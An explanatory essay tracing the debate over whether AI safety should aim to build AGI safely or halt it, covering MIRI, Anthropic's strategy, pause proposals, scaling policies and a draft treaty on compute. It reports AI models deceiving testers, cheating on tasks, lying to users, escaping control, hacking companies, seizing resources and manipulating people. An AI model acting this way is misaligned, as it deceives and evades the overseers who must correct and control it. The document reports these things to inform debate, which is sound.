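# Should AI safety aim to make AGI safe or to stop AGI being built?

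## How the two aims arose, 2000 to 2022

Many people who study the risks of advanced AI think it could kill everyone, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, and solve the safety problems along the way. Others want governments to stop anyone building it, for some years or until somebody can show that it is safe. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, which might follow AGI and would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

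There are several positions between carrying on and stopping, and people often use one word for all of them. From the loosest to the strictest, they are:

- Building carefully: developers keep making more capable models and put serious effort into alignment, testing and safeguards.
- Pacing: developers or governments slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it.
- A conditional pause: a halt that begins only when a stated danger sign or capability appears.
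- A pause: a temporary halt to training more capable models.
- A prohibition: a legal ban that stays until a stated safety condition is met.

Many proposed bans target superintelligence rather than all AGI, and few of their supporters want them to last forever. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now campaigns for an international halt, holds that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Plenty of people also want both more alignment research and a slowdown. They disagree about whether the research can keep up with ever stronger models or whether a halt has to come first to give it time.

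### MIRI, from building AI to despair

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. If that were true, building it sooner would be better, and safety would need no separate work.

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption in the early 2000s. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 designs and realised that they would have been deadly if they had been coherent enough to do anything. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He himself used to give the standard reply, that a project which delays for safety will lose to projects that don't care. He had come to think that AI researchers could vividly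 imagine losing to a rival but could not really imagine killing everyone by mistake, and that even the best project available could do so if it wasn't good enough.

Yudkowsky's decision to stop applied only to his own work, and he was not asking for a law. The institute still planned to build an AI, but it now wanted a "Friendly AI" whose benevolence its designers had worked out beforehand. As late as 2011 he described his job as figuring out how to build one and then building it. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also wrote that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the cautious project would not be first. Safety-minded companies later based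 much of their case on those two points.

In 2013 the institute, by now called MIRI, softened its mission from creating a Friendly AI to making sure that smarter-than-human AI went well. It would build such an AI itself only as a last resort. It turned to mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoning agent should work, including how it could safely modify itself. From 2017 it put most of its hope in a largely confidential programme that involved more engineering. The researchers wanted to build AI on new foundations that would let people align it from the start, instead of using gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through vast numbers of small automatic adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main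 effort.

By June 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and he listed his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He despaired because he thought humanity had a deadline and only one try. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he wrote, ordinary science would solve the problem. He also did not require perfect alignment, and would have settled for a useful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

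The single try matters because engineers normally learn from failure, and they can't if the first serious failure kills everyone. Developers can train and correct an AI while it is too weak to do much harm, but its good behaviour then has to continue when the system becomes strong enough to cause such a failure. Some faults, such as behaving well in order to deceive the programmers, may not appear until the system is fairly advanced.

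The deadline comes from competition. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He argued that a leader that built only a weak, safe system would not stop them. The leader would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", his term for an action big enough to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AGI. His example was burning all the world's AI chips, which he said was a mild overestimate of what the task required. An AI that could do that would itself be dangerous, so its developers would still have to make it safe on the first try.

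He thought the field of AI safety was making no progress on any of this, because most researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. He also dismissed trying to stop AGI. He argued that if all the powerful developers held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software halted worldwide. So in mid-2022 the field's best-known pessimist had no plan for making AGI safe or for stopping it from being built.

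Many alignment researchers rejected this picture, as a commenter under *AGI Ruin* pointed out. They expected capabilities to grow gradually, no project to get far ahead of the rest, and smaller disasters to give warning before any system could destroy the world. In that case there may be no single critical try, and the job is to get better at overseeing each generation of models. Careful building makes good sense if they are right, but much less if the worst faults stay hidden until late. No experiment available in 2022 could settle which would happen.

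### The case for careful builders at the front

Yudkowsky assumed that somebody would build AGI, and despaired. Others made the same assumption and concluded that careful people should be among the builders.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), written just as OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander modelled AI progress as a race between "Dr. Good", who understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and "Dr. Amoral". He was much less worried about villains, because he thought that if anybody had usable control over the first superintelligence, that would already be more than humanity had a right to expect.

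Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the main case of people acting on the idea. Part of its reasoning is scientific, in that its leaders expect large models to surprise them and so want to study frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, directly. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, says the company aims to speed up safety work in particular and to prepare for safety turning out to be anything from easy to extremely hard. A sympathetic reader repeated Legg's first point, commenting that nobody knows how to make real progress without experiments, so somebody has to find a way to make experiments work. This is a good argument if safety is easy or moderately hard, but if it is very hard, scaling up models in order to study them is itself the dangerous act.

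The rest of the reasoning, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "race to the top", concerns other companies. He looked back on it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He starts by arguing that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If many companies can build powerful AI, then how they build it matters a great deal.

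Next, one company develops good safety methods and publishes them so that others can adopt them. It also makes its responsible practices visible, which attracts talented people and forces rivals to match the practices to compete for staff. Amodei says that whenever a candidate joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had done so. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Finally, the company publishes its analyses of the risks and argues for sensible laws, so that outsiders can better oversee the industry. If all this works, the total risk is lower than if the company had never existed.

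Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. The mechanism he describes is plausible, since firms do compete for scarce engineers, but it probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival can publish a safety report to please recruits and lose very little. It would lose far more by holding back a model for six months, and the pressure to attract recruits may not be enough to make it do that.

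The main objection is that every company founded to develop AI carefully is also another competitor at the frontier. It raises money, trains stronger models and gives its rivals something to catch up with. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But he is judging his own company, and nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without it. He has since come to favour a slower pace, but still rejects a stop or a pause.

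Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more basic objection in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their later book. They argue that it makes no difference who wins the race if nobody knows how to align the AI: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." This objection is decisive if nobody can solve alignment. But if alignment is merely difficult, and a careful team might succeed where a careless one would fail, then it matters a lot who builds the AI, and Amodei's argument keeps most of its force.

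### Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown

By 2022 the people worried about AI and the people building it largely moved in the same social circles. Alexander, in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), asked listeners to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists formed a single "fossil fuel community" and all went to the same parties. In these AI circles, people did not readily propose shutting down their friends' work.

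In December 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained of a double standard among people in her circle. For a decade and a half they had been willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, but when that proved too hard, they thought it delusional to try to coordinate many people not to build the bad kind. She used "slowing down" broadly, to include reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety.

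Grace had collected the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI down. A slowdown in the United States would give the lead to less careful countries, and a campaign against AI companies would hurt the most careful ones most. A worldwide agreement looked impossible. Criticism would make enemies of AI researchers, whose goodwill the safety community wanted. She suspected less respectable motives too. People who loved technology hated to sound like Luddites, some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, and building minds out of mathematics is very interesting. Others seemed to take "slow down AI" to mean sabotage, when it could just as well mean persuading companies to agree on when to hold back a model.

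She countered the feeling that technology can't be stopped by listing valuable technologies that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early recombinant DNA researchers organised their own moratorium and then drew up rules that prohibited certain experiments. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though she knew of no explicit agreement between them, and China imprisoned the scientist who tried to modify babies. She also listed nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering.

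These cases show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for AI. Governments could easily hold back genetically modified crops because hardly anyone depended on them yet, whereas fossil fuels, which whole economies run on, have proved far harder to give up. AI in 2022 was more like the crops, but a slowdown would be harder to arrange the longer it was delayed, because more people would come to depend on AI.

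Her answer to the claim that a race leaves no choice is the most original part of the essay. In a true arms race, she says, each side does better by building whatever the other does. She then changes the prize. Suppose that building costs one unit, and that a side which builds alone takes ten units from the other. Suppose also that any building at all carries some chance of a disaster that costs both sides ten. One side's expected payoffs then look like this:

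| What happens | No chance of disaster | 50% chance | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Your rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no chance of disaster, each side should always build. With certain disaster, a case Grace calls the "suicide race", neither side should build, even if the other does. At a 50% chance, each side does best by copying the other. The same payoffs imply an ordinary arms race when the chance of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each side wants to match the other, and above 90% neither should build.

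The numbers are invented, as Grace says, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times a research budget. A larger loss would lower the 45% boundary, giving each side reason to hold off at smaller risks as long as the other did too. It would not move the 90% boundary, because once one side builds, the danger exists whatever the other does. But each side acts on the risk it believes in, which may differ from the real one. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% may see an arms race where its neighbour sees mutual suicide, and it will build. The disagreement about racing therefore depends on the disagreement about how dangerous AGI is, and a good part of slowing down would be changing minds about the danger. Grace was fairly hopeful about that. She noted that the median machine learning researcher in surveys already put the chance of human extinction from AI at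 5 to 10%, and she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would lead to a decent delay.

She also tried a richer model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities and some of its safety work helps the other. In one example, the rival is racing as fast as it can and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety gives up any chance of being first, and half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. It is still the best choice in the model, because a rival winning with half-decent safety is better than winning yourself with almost none. Other settings give the opposite result. She claimed only that the case for racing is far from obvious, and she remained unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term was a good idea.

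She added that if only the fear of China pushing ahead keeps the United States from accepting limits on AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

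## 2023: the first calls for a pause and the case against them

Grace wrote mostly for people who already worried about AI, but three months later the idea of slowing down reached a wider audience. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Other work on AI would continue during the pause, while labs and outside experts wrote shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

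More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No pause followed. On the day the letter made the news, the British government promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Six months later Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

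Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and limit how much compute (calculation used to train or run a model) anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

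Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later, Yudkowsky clarified that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as precedent. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and he didn't expect anyone to adopt his plan. Still, this was a change from 2022, when he had dismissed trying to stop AGI at all. He got "a tiny flash of hope" from hearing that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, came up at a White House press briefing.

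Ars Technica's *Fearing loss of control, AI critics call for 6-month pause in AI development* (2023) noted that criticism of the letter began at once. The AI ethics scholars Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose work the letter cites in its first footnote, objected with two co-authors that it drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. This objection concerns priorities and does not settle whether the future danger is real. Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, objected to the delay itself. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that October that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this was a form of murder.

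### The September debate and compute overhang

The more searching arguments came from people who agreed about the danger. In September 2023 the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, hosted a debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. Everyone taking part thought AI might be catastrophic, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most thought companies would need that long anyway to prepare their next big training run. Participants also repeated two objections from Grace's list, that a pause would let China catch up and that it would hurt the most careful companies most.

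They also worried about compute overhang, the unused computing power that builds up during a pause. Chips keep improving while training is limited, so when the limit ends, every developer can immediately train a much bigger model. In the invented example below, a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, and a developer's budget for its largest training run stays the same.

Illustration: compute in the largest training run, where the starting level is 1

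| Time | No cap | Three-year cap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After 1 year | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| After 2 years | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Just before the cap ends | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Just after the cap ends | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Both paths lead to the same level of capability, but under the cap nobody can study the models in between. Gradual progress seems safer, because developers can find and fix faults in each model before building a stronger one.

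OpenAI had used this argument in February 2023 to defend building AGI sooner and releasing models gradually. It suggested that the safest combination was to reach AGI soon and progress slowly from there, partly because less spare compute would have built up by then. The same statement said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute. The letter's signatories quoted that line and added, "That point is now."

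How serious the overhang is depends on how long the pause lasts. On the numbers above, six months would produce a jump of only about 1.2 times. For longer pauses, one reply is that a cap on training would also reduce demand for chips, so chip makers would invest less and hardware would improve more slowly. wolajacy (2026), who opposes pausing, gives this reply some support in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, arguing that investment drives AI progress in the short run and that a pause would probably end the boom. If that is right, the overhang would be smaller. Some demand would remain, though, because companies would still want chips to run the models they already had.

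Governments could also lift the cap in steps. If they let the size of the largest training run double every year after the three-year cap, developers would catch up with where they would have been without a cap after three years, without a sudden leap. They would still be advancing twice as fast as normal during those years, and a government under pressure from rivals might not keep to the schedule. So the objection is strongest against a pause of several years that limits training but not chips or algorithms. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, although he favours trying hard to make restraint possible. He points out that algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips, so any compute outside the limits becomes more dangerous every year.

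### Was alignment going well?

Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, made the most optimistic case in the debate. Like Yudkowsky, she thought engineers need to learn from failures, but she concluded that a pause would make that harder. Alignment researchers would be left testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. The field had been through something like a pause before 2020, when researchers had no capable general-purpose model to study. They produced a lot of theory, and in her view much of it was wrong and some of it still misled people.

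Her technical argument was that developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Nobody has that access to a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Gradient descent adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction improves the model's score, and a secret plan to kill people does nothing to earn good ratings from human testers. She therefore expected training to weaken such a plan.

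Other participants thought this might produce an AI that says nice things to the people who have power over it while keeping different goals. Training scores a model's behavior, so a model that behaves well because it cares can earn the same score as one that behaves well because somebody is watching. When that happens, gradient descent does not favor the first. Nobody in the debate settled the point.

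More evidence came in September 2025, when OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to detect that it was being tested, which explained part of the fall.

The events of 2026 were worse for Belrose's argument. In a post marking a year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. They say groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access, and that agents manipulated people in a similar incident at Anthropic. All three campaign for a halt, and their account reflects that, but OpenAI acknowledged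 the hacking at the end of July.

After this, it is hard to argue that alignment was comfortably keeping up. Belrose's other claim, that alignment research needs capable models, looks stronger than it did in 2023. GPT-4 could not have done any of these things, so researchers with only GPT-4 would have had no such behaviour to examine. Researchers could examine it because the agents were still too weak to do fatal harm, and Yudkowsky does not expect that to last.

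### Stopping now or stopping later

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted a long pause on large training runs under an international agreement. For much the same reasons as Yudkowsky, he expected smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone if any developer built it soon, so he cared little whether a pause made careful developers lose their lead. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab rejected that premise and many of Bensinger's conclusions.

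Holly Elmore, who went on to lead the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, thought safety advocates had spent too long trying to influence companies and officials in private. She argued that most Western publics dislike AI and that a demand to pause it is easy to understand. She wanted companies to have to show that their products were safe, and she was already leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office. The lab researcher feared that public pressure would lead companies to favour safety work that looked good over work that helped.

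Belrose expected any real pause to differ from the one its supporters had in mind. She thought the least careful researchers would move to countries that hadn't paused, or work remotely on computers there. Companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and when to restart would become a culture-war issue. She also thought an authority strong enough to prevent all this worldwide might become a permanent tyranny. David Manheim, a policy researcher who supported a moratorium, answered that most treaties do some good without fully working and that none so far had led to global tyranny. Alexander still expected a total stop to last a few decades at most, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually let people train dangerous models on laptops.

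The lab researcher proposed a conditional pause. The trigger might be a model that could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability. Developers would then stop until they could show that the danger would not arise. Researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came, and by then the evidence might have persuaded more people to support a long one. A conditional pause would also be easier to agree on, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. Alexander described an idealised version in which the West is on the verge of dangerous AI, has a two-year lead over China, and pauses for just under two years.

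Nobody knows where the verge is. A commenter on the forum compared the plan to walking towards a cliff in thick mist and intending to stop at the last moment. Agreeing on a stop, passing laws and negotiating with other countries takes years, so a government that waits for the alarm may have nothing ready. This seems to me a good objection to waiting for the alarm before preparing, but a weaker one to agreeing on the trigger early and building the means to enforce a stop in the meantime.

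Manheim concluded from the debate that the two camps differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. People optimistic about alignment opposed pausing, and most pessimists seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

Companies adopted the conditional pause through responsible scaling policies, in which they promise to tie further development to safety measures at set capability levels. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, committing to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

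Holden Karnofsky supported these policies, although he wanted much more. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder of AI safety work, but was writing for himself. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built AGI soon on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now, and the pause would cover chips and algorithms as well as training.

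He feared that campaigning for this would instead produce a partial pause with loopholes. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a law might ban large training runs and leave every other route to stronger AI open. Progress could be extraordinarily fast once the pause ended. He still thought a partial pause would probably do good if it came from an American law with broad public support, even with weak enforcement, but would do harm if it came from an executive order that the next president was likely to cancel. He thought scaling policies could win over people who saw the risk as small or distant, and he expected governments to follow with stricter rules.

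In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused many safety people of lying. They said these people privately believed all AGI progress should stop but publicly promoted scaling policies to seem reasonable and keep their influence. They said this made their own campaign harder, because politicians kept hearing that most of the safety community, meaning the people around Open Philanthropy, disagreed with a stop. They wanted Open Philanthropy to declare in a press release that a sane world would halt AGI progress.

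Commenters objected to the word "lying". One wrote that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the labs believed in a stop at all. Karnofsky, at least, stated his preference openly that month. But Leahy and Alfour had a point that outsiders could easily take support for a scaling policy to mean that experts thought scaling was safe.

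The promises to pause have since become weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to halt whenever its safeguards fell short, whatever other companies did, but in February 2026 it narrowed this to a promise to delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The policies did lead to some safeguards, such as the stricter protections against weapons misuse that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, but these burden a company far less than a halt would.

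Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests another reason such promises are fragile. A conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its models and its rivals, which companies seldom do. A conditional pause may therefore be no easier to obtain than a plain promise to stop.

### The fear that a pause would never end

Most people in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary. But Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, put the probability of a long de facto ban at between 10% and 50%. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, and to regulators so strict that companies almost stopped building nuclear power plants. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing a huge overhang, or need ever harsher international enforcement to survive. The anonymous lab researcher replied that governments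 could also restrict chip development and AI research, which would be much easier than policing every computer on Earth.

Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly, because treaties usually fail by being too weak. But he did worry about a future without AI, in which he put the chance of death or severe decline within a century at over 50%, mainly because of engineered diseases and failing institutions. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He still favoured short, well-timed pauses, which he thought could make AI much safer without adding much to the other risks.

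The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of AI, has also come to worry about the opposite mistake, and said in late 2023 that it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed advanced AI. In a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, he compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would end ageing and give them about 1,400. Launching it would then raise their expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years equals about 40 expected years.

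This calculation compares launching now with never launching, and it counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations will accept far less risk. Waiting can also make AGI safer, and once Bostrom allows for that, the best strategy in his models is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

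In November 2026, some people worried about AI also feared that development, once stopped, would never restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the risk of stopping for an extremely long time is low, and that stopping dangerous AI too late would be far worse than stopping too much AI. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think, and she sees no reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a later one.

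wolajacy, writing later that month, feared that investors would be hard to win back after a pause. That could mean a long delay, but investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps, and it is a weak reason to expect a permanent one. Grace's reply does less for people who would die waiting. One of the cases on her 2022 list, the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, did come to an end, but only after about thirty years.

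## 2024 and 2025: plans for a ban and plans for building first

MIRI had worked on the technical problem of alignment for about twenty years when it announced in January 2024 that it would now put policy first, communication second and research last. Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, explained that the staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. They were more hopeful because officials and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected. In December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum on AI risk by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday was.

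In May, MIRI (2024) set out the campaign in a communications strategy, under the heading "Shut it Down". It aimed to convince the major powers to end frontier development worldwide. MIRI expected normal political bargaining to weaken any bill until it was useless, so its staff would tell policymakers bluntly that superintelligence would kill them and their children. In the meantime, MIRI made the smaller request that governments and companies build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls on compute that would let them halt development if they ever decided to. A conditional pause would also require these agreements and controls.

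One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change and expected persuading decision-makers inside the AI companies to achieve more than regulation, at least over the next one to three years.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in a book in September 2025. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems through gradient descent and do not design them. Nobody can read the resulting network well enough to say what it is trying to do.
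2. Training a system to behave well does not fix its goals. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and sex because these helped them survive and have children, and people went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception.
3. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have uses for the resources people need to live, and would be able to take them.
4. Nobody can correct the first failure of this kind, because nobody survives it.

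They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding, everyone dies.

In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter case written separately from the book, MIRI staff add that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability grows like that, developers will have little time to study systems at roughly the human level.

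Few critics dispute the first premise. The philosopher William MacAskill attacked the second, arguing that evolution is a poor comparison because developers can choose what to reward, test the result and try again. MIRI's researchers reply that nobody can set a network's goals by hand, and that current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users even though their developers try hard to prevent it. This is good evidence that training is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that a model with slightly wrong goals would aim to get rid of people.

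Clara Collier disputed the fourth premise in a review for the magazine Asterisk, which a commenter quotes under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. MIRI's older arguments relied on an AI improving itself so quickly that nobody could react. The book relies less on this, and Collier thought the claim that there is only one try didn't hold without it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that even if progress is gradual, there is a first system that could win if it tried, and lessons from systems that couldn't win may not apply to it. He is right that there must be a first one, but the smaller the steps, the more the last system that couldn't win will resemble it, so the speed of progress still matters a good deal to how worrying the single try is.

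The company Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, complained in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no evidence could count against the story. Good behavior by today's models is dismissed because it is too early to tell, while bad behavior is taken as confirmation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some endings are easier to predict than the path to them, just as everybody knows that an ice cube will melt in hot water though nobody can say where each molecule will go. But people know this because they have seen a lot of ice melt. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise objected that the book's case depends on unsettled questions.

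A year after publication, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed the book's admirers, who included Bengio, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and recalled that a congressman had held up a copy in Congress. They also described how groups of escaped AI agents had chosen leaders, put pressure on one another and investigated their own mortality. Nobody had set out to train agents to do that, which supports the second premise. But people wiped out those groups and started again, so developers could still correct these failures. In October 2026, Soares said that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). This is less certain than the book's title because the title only applies if somebody builds superintelligence, and people may still choose not to.

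### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a ban is the full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI progress before anyone built an AGI able to automate AI research, because such an AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence.

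The main limits apply to training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Countries would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train one further with more than 10^23 operations. The 10^24 limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. The authors set the limit cautiously because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

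Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table compares the time a hidden cluster would need for a run at the 10^24 limit with the paper's estimate of when officials would have registered clusters of that size.

| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by |
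|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Officials would reach the smaller clusters at about the time the owner could finish one training run. (The draft gives countries only 120 days to declare everything, which looks optimistic given the last row of the table.) That run would not be a disaster, because with 2025 methods it would produce a model weaker than some that anyone could already download. A serious attempt at superintelligence would presumably need far more chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, and the authors think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

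New chips are also fairly easy to track, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track, and the paper estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and power meters, and could make owners connect their chips with slow cables. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still letting owners run finished models. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also demand to inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

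This last provision has a weakness, because the treaty's governing council would have to agree unanimously to each of these inspections, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The authors expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own spies as well, which the veto would make necessary.

### Could it work?

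The treaty depends most on its limits on research. By the draft's figures, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, developers could match a 2025 training run of 10^26 operations with 10^24 operations a little over four years later. Eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers, and a treaty that covered only data centres would not stop them. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. It would still allow work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

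Governments would monitor researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. This is more practical than it sounds because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But the authors admit that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. A single breakthrough can also equal years of normal progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

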